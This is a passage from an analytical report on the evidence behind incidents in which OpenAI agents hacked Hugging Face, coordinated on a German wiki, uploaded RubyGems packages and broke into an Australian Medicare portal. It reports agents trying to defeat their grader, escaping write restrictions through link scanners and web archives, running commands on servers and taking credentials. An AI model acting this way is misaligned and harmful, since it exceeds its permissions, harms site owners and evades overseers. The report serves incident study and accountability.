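OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the period to be examined, supplied the evidence and could delete facts from the result. That is a serious limitation even if everyone involved acted honestly. The dates it chose excluded two matters that readers would want an outsider to examine. Agents had been exchanging messages on the same internal server during training since May, and agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. OpenAI describes both in its technical report, but the public has no independent account of either.

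The investigators had not read OpenAI's technical report before it was published, and confirming it was not part of their task. Neither document verifies the other, though readers who see both could easily assume so. They overlap, and where they agree, the agreement is some evidence that they are correct, but both draw on OpenAI's data.

The redactions are harder to assess from outside. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things on the day the reports came out. Wijk and colleagues mark several gaps themselves, including details of how OpenAI trained the main model and how large the agents' budgets were. They quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought in their private report to OpenAI, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. They paraphrased others and marked the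 paraphrases. They also state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This public commitment is a useful safeguard because OpenAI could not credibly make the same claim itself.

The right to redact seems more worrying than the credits. Companies pay their auditors, and people still rely on the auditors' opinions, partly because the companies cannot edit them. The more serious effect of the credits was probably on the method, because the investigators could spend them only on OpenAI's models, and the tool they got for free was one of the models under investigation.

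Wijk and colleagues also disclose in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They were conscious that a difficult experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they say this affected "judgment calls" in the drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but a reader cannot tell which passages would have been different without this pressure.

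The outside investigators defend the exercise by arguing that they learned a great deal early, while OpenAI was still investigating, and that OpenAI had no obligation to let them in. They describe its staff as forthcoming. When they complained about incomplete data, they got more, and they revised their findings substantially after each return visit. They think the investigation sets an "excellent precedent".

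The results support much of this. Without the investigation, the public would have had no outside account of the agents' reasoning, and the report contains a lot that embarrasses OpenAI. But the investigation sets a precedent for access that the developer grants and can limit. If OpenAI had refused to extend the first visit, the investigators would have had to publish using 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, or not publish.

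Criminal investigators would not need an invitation. In early August, Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law Amazon had used against Perplexity. It is doubtful that a prosecutor could show the necessary intent, because OpenAI had not told the agents to attack anyone. The question still matters for the evidence, because prosecutors can compel a company to produce records and do not let it choose the dates.

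### What each side could see

The accounts agree on the outline of the attack. They differ most on matters that only one side had the records to answer.

| Question | From Hugging Face's side | From OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agents were they? | Pointers to OpenAI, but no firm identification by 16 July | OpenAI's, once it had compared details with Hugging Face |
| How many took part? | A "swarm" of sandboxes in the first disclosure, "the agent" in the timeline | About 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
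| What did they want? | Probably the solutions to the test | Mainly information about how the test was scored |
| What customer content did they access? | Five datasets | Private benchmark files and rows from private datasets |
| Why did the attack subside? | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July | Many agents had stopped early on 12 July |

The number of agents is the clearest example. Hugging Face's first disclosure describes actions spread across many short-lived sandboxes, so the company knew it was not dealing with a single program on a single machine. Even so, the summary in its timeline refers throughout to "the agent". The agents shared credentials, tools and an outside base, so Hugging Face probably had no reliable way to tell 700 agents from a few very busy ones. OpenAI's records contain a separate transcript for each run, and the investigators used the records to estimate that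 about 95% of the agents involved were running the research model and about 5% GPT-5.6 Sol.

The number of agents matters because hundreds that recruit one another pose a different safety problem from a single agent that goes wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents achieved things together that one probably could not have alone. Hugging Face could reconstruct the effects of this cooperation but could not tell that the agents had cooperated.

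Hugging Face inferred, with a caveat, that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's answers, because they had taken datasets connected with it. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' reasoning, reached a different conclusion. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. They had already found another way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They hoped files on Hugging Face would show how the scoring worked, so that they could get round it.

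An agent looking for either thing would have opened much the same files, so nobody could have determined the motive from Hugging Face's logs. The inside account is probably closer to the truth, but it is the kind of finding that depends most on the analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, still describes the agents as looking for material that included solutions.

Hugging Face's figures also don't show, on their own, why the attack ended. Its count fell by about half on 12 July and by more than two-thirds on 13 July, when its staff shut the intruders out. The staff's work explains only part of this decline, because a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main organisers of the attack, had already stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The investigators think some outside process ended those agents' runs, but do not know what it was. Hugging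 Face shut out the agents that were left. The transcripts record some of them finding that their stolen credentials no longer worked, so the two companies' records support each other on this point.

Other details match less closely. OpenAI writes that an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues write that it found two working ones. The difference could be a matter of definition, but both numbers come from people who read OpenAI's records, and neither report explains it. OpenAI also counts 41 Hugging Face workers (the processes that handle datasets) on which agents ran code, while noze mentions a group of eleven nodes, the machines on which such workers run. Those two figures may both be right, because one node can host several workers.

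The accounts seem to differ on whether the agents changed Hugging Face's source code. According to noze's summary of the timeline, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents could change its code, but its review found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to its automated workflows. OpenAI reports that on 13 July agents modified a private repository, opened a draft proposal for a change and triggered an automated job. Somebody then closed the proposal and deleted the branch, and nothing from it reached a release. noze also mentions the proposal, so its summary may have compressed a more careful statement by Hugging Face. Or the review may have covered the repositories only as they stood afterwards, and so missed the deleted branch. GitHub, where Hugging Face kept the code, presumably has its own record of when the branch appeared and who deleted it.

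## Agent activity found in public archives and scanning services

Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion worked from Hugging Face's or OpenAI's private logs. In September 2026, several groups of researchers without such access reconstructed other agent activity from public records: the edit history of an old German wiki, packages on a software registry, a link scanner's reports and a Portuguese web archive. OpenAI has confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Attribution of much of the other activity depends on how well the patterns match.

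### A wiki that kept its old edits

On 4 September 2026, Von Arx and colleagues published about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on public wikis (*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*). Most were on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that had otherwise received only 20 edits in a decade. The researchers' best guess is that the agents were given timed questions to research on the web and were allowed to read the internet but not write to it. The agents found a way to post anyway and used the wiki to share answers and ways to get round their restrictions.

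The site's moderators deleted many of the pages, but the wiki keeps earlier versions, so the researchers could rebuild most of them. They put a copy online for anyone to download, after removing personal information and the posts of ordinary users. Some pages are lost because DSE wiki saves only edits of more than 64 characters and another wiki, Fractal, saves only those of more than 100.

The agents first posted to DSE wiki on 24 May. According to Willison, a moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June, and the agents then made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They stopped abruptly on 22 June, except for a final burst of activity on 1 and 2 July.

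The site also publishes the network addresses of its visitors. Addresses that Von Arx and colleagues connect with OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, the day before the agents stopped, and 33 of them appeared on 26 June. The researchers conclude that OpenAI had discovered the message board and probably intervened. The addresses can't show what the visitors read or how they responded, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise. An outsider would normally need a company's internal messages to find out when its staff learned of a problem.

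The wiki also matters for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI had limited to the period from 26 June, four days after the main wiki activity ended. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, said the wiki activity was unrelated and would not have featured in any report on Hugging Face. Von Arx and colleagues agree that the two groups of agents were probably distinct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the wiki was still important missing evidence, because it showed that agents could start behaving this way on harmless search tasks. The later findings support Mowshowitz, since nearly all involve agents looking up ordinary statistics.

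About half of the usernames on the wiki suggested OpenAI, including one that was "OpenAIResearcher". Usernames alone are no better evidence than a User-Agent. But *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI then publicly confirmed that the agents were its own. A company has little reason to admit to something like this falsely. The confirmation also gave other researchers posts of known origin, with dates, targets and habits to compare with what they found elsewhere.

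Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers began looking for agent activity almost at once. Reuters spoke to several of them about their methods. Many searched for text from the wiki that also appeared on other sites at around the same time. Others matched usernames, or looked for activity aimed at the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. In some cases they traced network addresses to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but this is weak evidence because many other companies use Azure too. The volunteers' counts of affected sites differed and Reuters could not verify each one, but everyone it spoke to put the number above ten.

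### Packages on RubyGems

One of the volunteers, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, noticed that agents had probably also uploaded files to RubyGems, a registry where programmers publish packages of Ruby code. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) followed this up in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, using the public packages and conversations with the people who run the affected services.

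The first agent package has been dated to 5 May. On 11 and 12 May the agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, which closed registration to new users for four days. Security companies examined the packages at the time but could not work out their purpose. The packages collected public information from the websites of UK local authorities.

Kitts and colleagues had several reasons to suspect OpenAI. They ran some of the packages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, which rated them as entirely AI-generated. They acknowledge that this is evidence of an AI author but doesn't show which AI it was. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed "oai" as the author. The packages also fetched the same sort of material as the wiki agents, by similar means.

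Willison (2026), in a blog post that borrows the report's title, finds the overlap with the wiki the most convincing of these. That seems right, because the wiki agents' habits were not public in May and so nobody could have been imitating them, whereas anyone can put three letters in a package name. The security companies, which had the same packages four months earlier, were baffled because they had no wiki to compare them with.

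Some of the packages contained an attempt to steal users' access keys. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether it succeeded or why the agents tried it. They also report that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison sees two possible explanations for this, and the packages are consistent with both. Either OpenAI could not find the episode in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to say.

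### Why a link scanner and a web archive had copies

The wiki and RubyGems kept their records in public. The government sites that agents visited generally do not publish theirs, but some of the visits left public traces because the agents reached the sites through other services.

One was urlquery.net, which people use to check whether a link is dangerous. A user submits a web address, and the service opens it in its own browser and produces a report with the page's title, a screenshot and the addresses the browser contacted. Unless the scan is private, anyone can find and read the report, which helps others who receive the same link.

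The other was Arquivo.pt, a non-profit archive that preserves web material from as far back as 1996 for research. Its ArchivePageNow feature saves a page immediately when a user requests it. The archive stores the copy under the page's full address and records the time.

Suppose the agent from the permit example could not open the council's fees page directly. It could ask urlquery to scan the page, or Arquivo.pt to save it, and then read the public copy. The council's access log would show the network address of the scanner or archive, so an officer reading the log might attribute the visit to that service rather than to the agent. A page's address often includes the search terms, so the agent's question might still be on record.

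*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agents relied on urlquery's public reports to get their results back. Their restricted tools could fetch simple pages but could not work as a full browser, which urlquery has. An agent with unrestricted web access would have had no reason to leave this public record.

These records are credible evidence because both services made their copies automatically, months before anyone complained, and neither had a stake in the outcome. Those facts would count in their favor under the test from *Palmer v. Hoffman*. The records are weaker on attribution, because a public copy of a request may not identify who submitted it. The services' private server logs may include the submitters' network addresses, and an investigator with legal powers could presumably request those logs.

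### Telling agents from people

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research laboratory, and collaborators at several other organisations have done the most detailed work on these two services. Cable and colleagues published a report on 23 September with a public dataset of roughly 30,000 urlquery scans, dated November 2025 to September 2026, that may have come from agents. A week later they extended the work to Arquivo.pt in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026).

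Before anyone can ask whose agents made these requests, they have to establish that agents made them. Volume is the easiest sign, but it isn't conclusive. On 17 June, Arquivo.pt received more than 200,000 requests for data from a single US Department of Education website, an average of more than two a second over the whole day. A person couldn't make that many by hand, but an ordinary script could, and web archives presumably receive plenty of traffic from scripts.

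The requests also changed when they failed, which is a better sign of an agent. The earliest firm case in the urlquery data, on 6 March, involves Thai drug-enforcement statistics. The requester first asked for the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally submitted an address with a small custom program inside it. A fixed script would have kept repeating the first request. A patient programmer might have done this once, but from mid-April the same technique appears in thousands of requests on unrelated subjects.

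The Education Department requests are the most specific evidence, because Cable and colleagues could identify the question behind them. It comes from DeepSearchQA, a set of test questions that Google published to measure how well AI systems find information on the web. The question asks which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18, and it names the Education Department's site as the source.

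The archived addresses contain numeric codes for the year, the statistic and the state. Cable and colleagues decoded them and found that they matched this question. More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used a combination of codes that fits the question. Hardly anyone would want this comparison except to answer the test. The agents often tried code numbers in order until they found the right ones. A person with the site open in a browser would not need to do this, so it is less likely that the requests came from a script somebody wrote to look up the answer, though that is possible in principle.

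The archive's timestamps are precise enough to reconstruct short sequences of activity. In the 40 seconds before a crude attempt to bypass the site's filters, the requester submitted a series of odd values for the state, including zero, a negative number and a blank. Cable and colleagues suspect that some of these were tests of how the site handled unexpected input, but say the purpose of the series is unclear without the agents' reasoning.

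### From agents to OpenAI

Cable and colleagues found three minor and apparently unsuccessful break-in attempts in the urlquery data. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, Data USA, which pools US government statistics, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW). The researchers directly link the attempts on Data USA and the AIHW to the wiki agents, citing shared targets, tactics and timing.

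Two unconnected services, urlquery and the wiki, recorded agents looking for data from the same obscure source, the AIHW, at the same time. The attempts in the urlquery reports date from 20 and 21 June. On 21 June, an agent calling itself ResearchHelperY asked on the wiki for exact AIHW prescription figures for parts of the Australian state of Victoria, and for technical details of how to retrieve them. Data USA was also a frequent subject on the wiki, where several page titles include its name.

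The wider urlquery activity also matches the wiki's. It used many of the same data sources and collapsed on the same day, 22 June. The timing of the collapse is probably the best evidence in the report that one developer was behind both. Two developers might give their agents similar questions, and the agents might find similar workarounds, but the two developers are much less likely to stop on the same day. A ban by urlquery could explain a sudden drop in its own traffic, but not the drop on the wiki.

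The attributions are not equally firm, and Cable and colleagues are careful about the differences.

| Activity | Date | Public record | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on DSE wiki | 24 May to 2 July 2026 | Edit history | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Data USA | 28 May 2026 | urlquery | Direct link to the wiki agents |
| AIHW | 20–21 June 2026 | urlquery | Direct link to the wiki agents |
| US Department of Education | 17 June 2026 | Arquivo.pt | "oai" tags, similar tactics |
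| University of New Mexico | 25–26 May 2026 | urlquery | No direct link |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June 2026 | Arquivo.pt | Similar tactics, no confident attribution |
| Thai drug statistics | 6 March 2026 | urlquery | Technique reappears in the later activity |
| Theme parks, Thai government data | November 2025 | urlquery | Weak evidence that these were the same agents |

The archive held 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada about divorces in Canada between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen were rudimentary hacking attempts, and the rest were ordinary queries. These agents and those at the Education Department used the same archive in the same few weeks to look for similarly obscure facts. Despite these similarities, Cable and colleagues decline to attribute the requests to OpenAI with confidence.

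Transluce's later posts seem to support this caution. Its *Incident Investigations* page lists three October posts by volunteers. One reports that models from other developers (MiniMax, GLM and Grok) tried to get round a US agency's registration and bot checks while answering questions from a public benchmark. The other two describe agents that used public web services in much the same way as the wiki agents, and both are labelled "Model and operator unknown". So agents other than OpenAI's also behave this way. DeepSearchQA is public too, and any developer can run it, so matching an agent's activity to one of its questions identifies the task but not who set it.

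A small habit, such as a naming prefix, can be more distinctive than a tactic, but it can also mislead. Cable and colleagues' example of an "oai" tag is in a field named "zz". Several of the RubyGems packages' names also begin with "zz", and wiki agents gave backup pages names beginning with "ZZZ". Mowshowitz suggests that the prefix came from the wiki. Von Arx and colleagues report that on 19 June an agent there noticed the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and chose a name that would come last. But the Education Department requests date from 17 June and the RubyGems packages from 18 June or earlier, so that page cannot be the origin. The prefix may still connect the three groups, or it may just be a common way for programmers to name things that should sort to the bottom of a list.

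The latest activity is the hardest to attribute. Cable and colleagues found similar requests from as late as 16 September. Nolan (2026) reports in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that the activity may have continued until 20 September and included failed attempts to get into a cryptocurrency exchange. If those agents were OpenAI's, the stricter controls it had announced in August were not working. But this activity lacks the link by timing that helps attribute the June activity. By 16 September the wiki report had also been public for nearly two weeks, so anyone could have copied the agents' methods or their "oai" labels, as a joke or to test whether they worked. Records from before 4 September are therefore better evidence.

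Attributions also tend to get firmer as others repeat them. Nolan writes that Transluce connected the Data USA and AIHW attempts with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Transluce's report instead names the wiki agents, which both OpenAI and Von Arx and colleagues regard as separate from those that attacked Hugging Face.

### What the targets and OpenAI said

Outsiders who find such records can ask the targets to check their own records. Transluce notified the Education Department on 25 September, and a spokesperson replied that the department had seen no impact on its services. It notified the Canadian government on 28 September. A day later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said there was no sign "at this time" that anyone had compromised government systems (Constantin, 2026, *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada’s national archive*).

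Both replies are consistent with Transluce's finding that the attempts failed, but they provide little independent confirmation. A site can run normally while someone reads data they shouldn't, so "no impact on services" doesn't rule that out. Neither reply includes a count of requests from the archive's network addresses, though the targets' access logs should show those requests if their owners kept them. The logs could be used to check the archive's copies, and any similar probes they recorded from other addresses would show how much activity the archive had missed.

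OpenAI's replies are better evidence of whose agents were responsible. Constantin reports that OpenAI said its agents had reached the sites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. *Sistemas da OpenAI interferiram com sites do governo dos EUA* (Moreira, 2026) reports that the company maintained no data had leaked from the US sites. On the Canadian case, OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed the officials in charge of the government's review.

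The AIHW attribution received some support on the day it appeared, when Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites, including a Medicare portal. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think the announcement probably covers the incident they found.

### Forty-eight hours with public data

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, searched the same kinds of public record over the last weekend of September. Its team had 48 hours and no access to private logs. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the agents accessed data from 55 websites between March and 20 September. The sites included the FBI's crime data site and those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the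 data was public.

The number counts websites that the agents used in some way, so it gives little indication of how many they tried to break into. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that much of the activity was routine research with public information, which is consistent with most of what Asymmetric found. Smalley points out that no outside experts had confirmed the findings and that Asymmetric had given little detail on how it reached them. Asymmetric's longer report links to individual scans and archived requests, so readers can check those examples. To check the total, they would have to judge again, for every site, whether these agents and no one else had made the requests.

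Majid and colleagues found that agents had opened *staging environments*, the test versions of websites that owners use before publishing changes. One belonged to the AIHW. The scanner's record shows which spreadsheet the agents used (a set of monthly prescription figures) and how they summarised it. As far as Majid and colleagues know, all the data was already public, though the finding sounds worse than anything in Transluce's reports. It is compatible with Transluce's conclusion that the hacking attempts failed, because opening a badly protected test site may not require hacking.

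The agents had tried to create accounts with disposable email services, remote browsers and scanners. Some of their methods left records that have since been erased or that outsiders can't open, so Majid and colleagues could not establish everything the agents did. They therefore conclude that public information alone cannot rule out access to sensitive data. Cable and colleagues have the same difficulty with urlquery, whose users can make a scan private.

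Smalley quotes Pippa Thompson, one of Asymmetric's founders, as saying the agents may have been "deliberately using these tools to cover their tracks". A simpler explanation is that the agents opened disposable mailboxes because they needed to receive confirmation emails. These mailboxes delete their contents whatever the user intends, so the public record can't show which explanation is right. The agents' chain of thought, which OpenAI holds, would be much better evidence.

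The claim that the agents obtained no sensitive data is what Zhao would call undecidable from these records, because the scanner and the archive have only the requests that went through them. Transluce therefore limits its conclusion to the data it examined, saying that it has so far found no case "in these datasets" of agents reaching information that was not public. OpenAI's broader assurance about the US sites may well be true, but nobody can confirm it from the archives.

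### What the method finds and what it misses

Public records show that the activity began earlier than anyone had reported. The urlquery scans show activity from 6 March, about two months before the first package on RubyGems, and possibly from the previous November. According to Nolan, OpenAI had not disclosed any suspicious activity from before May.

Cable and colleagues use the same records to propose how the behaviour developed. In November the agents may have used urlquery only to look things up. By March they were finding ways round limits on their access, and by May and June they were probing websites for weaknesses. Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents could have learned this over one or more training runs, but stress that the evidence doesn't prove it. The finding would be serious if true, and OpenAI could probably check it by comparing the dates with its training records.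 The scans could instead have come from several unrelated models that each found the service independently.

The main weakness of this evidence is its coverage. A request appears only if an agent sent it through a service that kept a copy, published it and had not deleted it by September. Each service also has its own rules, such as the wiki's minimum length for saved edits. We can't estimate from these services what share of the activity they captured. If OpenAI blocks its agents from using link scanners and archives, as it probably should, the public will have even less evidence.

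The searches were also biased toward agents that resembled the wiki agents, because volunteers looked for "oai" labels, strings from the wiki and questions like those on the wiki. They could easily have missed an OpenAI agent that used neutral names and worked on another kind of task, or agents from a developer that nobody was looking for. Although most of these reports involve OpenAI, they are therefore poor evidence that its agents behave worse than other companies' agents.

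On 2 October, the day after Asymmetric's longer report appeared, Rocha (2026), in *Agente da OpenAI volta a infiltrar-se num site do governo australiano*, reported that more than 100 organisations had received alerts about agent activity. That is nearly twice Asymmetric's 55, which gives a rough indication of how much the outsiders missed. The two figures may not count the same thing, since an alert can be precautionary and one organisation can run several websites. The article also describes a second intrusion into an Australian government site, which happened in June but which the authorities had only just learned about from OpenAI.

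## The Australian Medicare portal: a dispute without published logs

Medicare is Australia's national health insurance scheme, run by the government agency Services Australia. The agency also runs the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where anyone can look up how often doctors bill for a treatment or what the government spends on a medicine. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents used that website to reach non-public files on the server.

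Neither OpenAI nor the government had released logs of the agent's activity by 25 September. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that day that researchers were asking whether the agent had needed to hack anything. The papers a minister tabled in parliament in November are emails and text messages, not logs. Outsiders have therefore had to rely on the two sides' statements, some of which conflict, and on archived copies of the website's code.

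### Eighty-three days from access to notice

The agent's task was harmless. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's later apology, the company had asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI ran the model only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. It expected the model to use published statistics, but the model had trouble finding them.

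The tabled papers run to almost 100 pages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws a timeline from them, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

- 19 June, around 4 to 5am (still 18 June in the United States): After a failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent gets into the Medicare portal.
- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally.
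- 10 September, 2.42am: OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September, 2.12pm: The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- 14 September: They begin testing whether the flaw it describes is real.
- 15 September: They confirm that it is.
- About 19 September: The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the incident, nine days after the email.

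Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on the morning of 24 September, Australian time, while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. OpenAI apologised in a post dated 28 September.

Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) gets 84 days by counting from the US date of the access to the Australian date of the email. The gap was 83 days in either country's time. The error does no harm in a headline, but an auditor who mixed the dates this way when matching OpenAI's log with the portal's would look at the wrong day.

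OpenAI took almost eight weeks to document the access and another four to report it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Kwon concluded that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

The form of the notice may also have caused some delay. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for people who report weaknesses in the agency's systems. Staff who read it quickly could have taken it for another such report and missed the admission that somebody had already used the weakness. The email's tone can't have helped. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* found it oddly casual for such a serious matter.

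### Four accounts

Albanese said the agent had found a way round repeated blocks on its requests, accessed non-public files without authorisation, and written files to an internal server. OpenAI replied that its models "took actions we did not intend". According to Novaknown, OpenAI also said the model had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. When Martin asked what technique the agent had used and what it had written, OpenAI had nothing to add.

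OpenAI had already told Services Australia much more. Its email of 10 September, which ABC News later obtained, described how the model had got in and a file it had created. Both parties had this email while the public argued about whether the agent had written anything.

| | OpenAI's email, 10 September | Government, 24 September | Inference from archived code, 25 September | OpenAI's post, 28 September |
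|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did the agent get in? | It made the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account | It got round repeated blocks | The site directed visitors to an address that needed no login | It found a way to gain non-public access and ran commands |
| What did it read? | Parts of internal program files and settings, and a list of files | Public and non-public files | The site's public code may already have contained the file names | Internal files, source code, credentials and aggregate statistics |
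| What did it write? | One small test file | Files on an internal server | Possibly chart images that the site made automatically | Files, with no number given |
| Did it reach personal data? | No evidence of this | None, as far as the government knew | No finding | No individual patient or client records |

The government and OpenAI agree that the agent wrote something, but their agreement differs from the one that linked OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion, where each company had found the same details in its own records. Services Australia had had OpenAI's email for two weeks before Albanese spoke, so the prime minister may have been repeating what OpenAI had told the agency. Investigators may also have found the files on their own. Cyber Daily's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic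 intelligence and cybersecurity agency, was still investigating the day he spoke.

### Whether the agent got past a barrier

Martin checked the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of dated copies of web pages, for the way in. The portal had required no login for over a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page, but also a guest mode that signs in any visitor automatically. A script on the site directed visitors to one of two *endpoints*, server addresses to which software sends requests. Anyone using the statistics service on the live server was directed to the guest endpoint. An agent that followed the site's own code would have reached that endpoint without a password.

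This is good evidence about the website. The Internet Archive saved the script on 4 April 2025, long before anyone had a reason to dispute it, and anyone can read the copy. Someone had already posted a similar reconstruction on social media, and Martin verified it independently. But the copy is more than fourteen months older than the agent's visit, so the site may have changed. It also doesn't show what the agent did once it reached the endpoint.

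That matters because a visitor with open access to a system can still do something its owner never meant to allow. The endpoint's address includes the name of SAS, a statistics package. A SAS "stored process" is a program on the server that runs when someone sends a request, using options included in the request. If the server doesn't check those options properly, a visitor may be able to run commands by putting them in the options. OpenAI's email is consistent with a flaw of that kind, but also with others. In the permit example, anyone may fill in the council's form, but an agent that typed a command into the surname field and got the server to run it would have done something quite different from applying for a permit.

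Martin's finding and OpenAI's email are compatible. There was probably no login to bypass, but the agent still made the server run commands its owner had not offered to run. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin that it was unclear whether this was "a hack in the normal sense of the term". That was a fair comment on 25 September, but three days later OpenAI wrote publicly that its model had run commands. The comment is now harder to defend, even though Kwon described the breach to the inquiry as "not super-sophisticated".

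The blocks that Albanese mentioned are still unexplained. If they were on the portal, its access log for the early hours of 19 June should show refused requests followed by accepted ones. Services Australia would hold that log, if it still exists. OpenAI's log should contain the same refusals as tool results, along with the model's reasoning after each one. Only OpenAI's log could show whether the model recognised the refusals as a prohibition or treated them as a technical fault to work around.

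The access log might not be enough to identify the commands. As with the permit form, it would normally omit the submitted text, so the line for a command could look the same as the line for a table of prescriptions. A record of the programs the server started would be much better evidence, but Services Australia would have one only if it had set up that monitoring before June.

For two other Australian sites in OpenAI's post, even complete logs would not show whether the agents' access was permitted. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and the settings of a reporting system. OpenAI wrote that it was unclear how much of this the public should have been able to access, because that depends on the policies of the Victorian Agency for Health Information. At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research,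 a public mapping tool gives every visitor's browser the credentials it needs. A model researching crime figures made requests through the tool and received configuration details, operational jobs and logs, and data about the website. The useful records would be the agencies' own rules on what each key was for, preferably written before the agents used them.

### Whether it wrote anything

Martin offered an innocent explanation for the files. Since at least 2018, the portal had saved a date-stamped image in a temporary folder whenever someone requested a chart, so any ordinary visitor could make the server write a file. This was a reasonable guess from the archive and might account for some other file. It doesn't account for the one in the email, in which OpenAI reported that the model had managed to "create and read back a small test file on the server".

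OpenAI referred to a "small test file" in its email but to "files" in its post. The difference deserves an explanation because a file left by an intruder can be a harmless test or a program that lets the intruder return. OpenAI wrote in the email that its review had found no evidence of ongoing access or deleted data.

The server's disk is the best place to check. Services Australia could look for the files and their creation times, and for copies in any backups made soon after 19 June. OpenAI's session log should contain the command that created each file. The two sides could then compare their records in both directions, as Dai and colleagues did with the harness logs in *Hearsay*. A file on the server with no matching command would mean that OpenAI's log was incomplete or that somebody else had used the same flaw. Somebody else could plausibly have used it, since the agency didn't know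 about the flaw until OpenAI pointed it out.

This kind of evidence may not survive twelve weeks. Servers clear temporary folders, and owners delete old logs. The agency's staff were also repairing and strengthening its systems while they investigated, which can destroy traces unless someone copies the disk first. An agent that can run commands on a server may also be able to change the logs stored there, so logs already sent to another machine would be more trustworthy.

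The agency's staff confirmed on 15 September that the flaw existed, which makes OpenAI's account plausible but doesn't show that its agent used the flaw. To establish that independently, they would need a trace of the agent's visit in June.

### Whether it reached personal data

The Australian government and OpenAI have never disagreed about whether personal records were accessed. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage". OpenAI wrote on 28 September that its model had not accessed individual patient or client records. Both claim that something did not happen, so the reliability of their claims depends on the records behind them.

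Telecompaper reports in *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* that the portal contains non-sensitive statistics, while Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, describe it as "containing private information". The first description fits the site's purpose better, but the server's connections to other systems matter more. Services Australia should have network diagrams and firewall rules that show those connections. If the server had no route to patient records, the agent could not have reached them directly from there, whatever commands it ran.

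It might have reached them with stolen passwords, however, and OpenAI's two accounts conflict on this point. The company told Services Australia by email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its post eighteen days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have discovered this later in its review. Or the email may have referred only to account holders' passwords, and the post may have included passwords that programs use to connect to one another, which are often stored in settings files. An agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to change its passwords immediately.

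OpenAI's log can show only whether its own agent used those credentials. To find out whether anyone else did, Services Australia and any other agency whose systems accept them would need to check their login records from 19 June until the passwords were changed.

### The government's response

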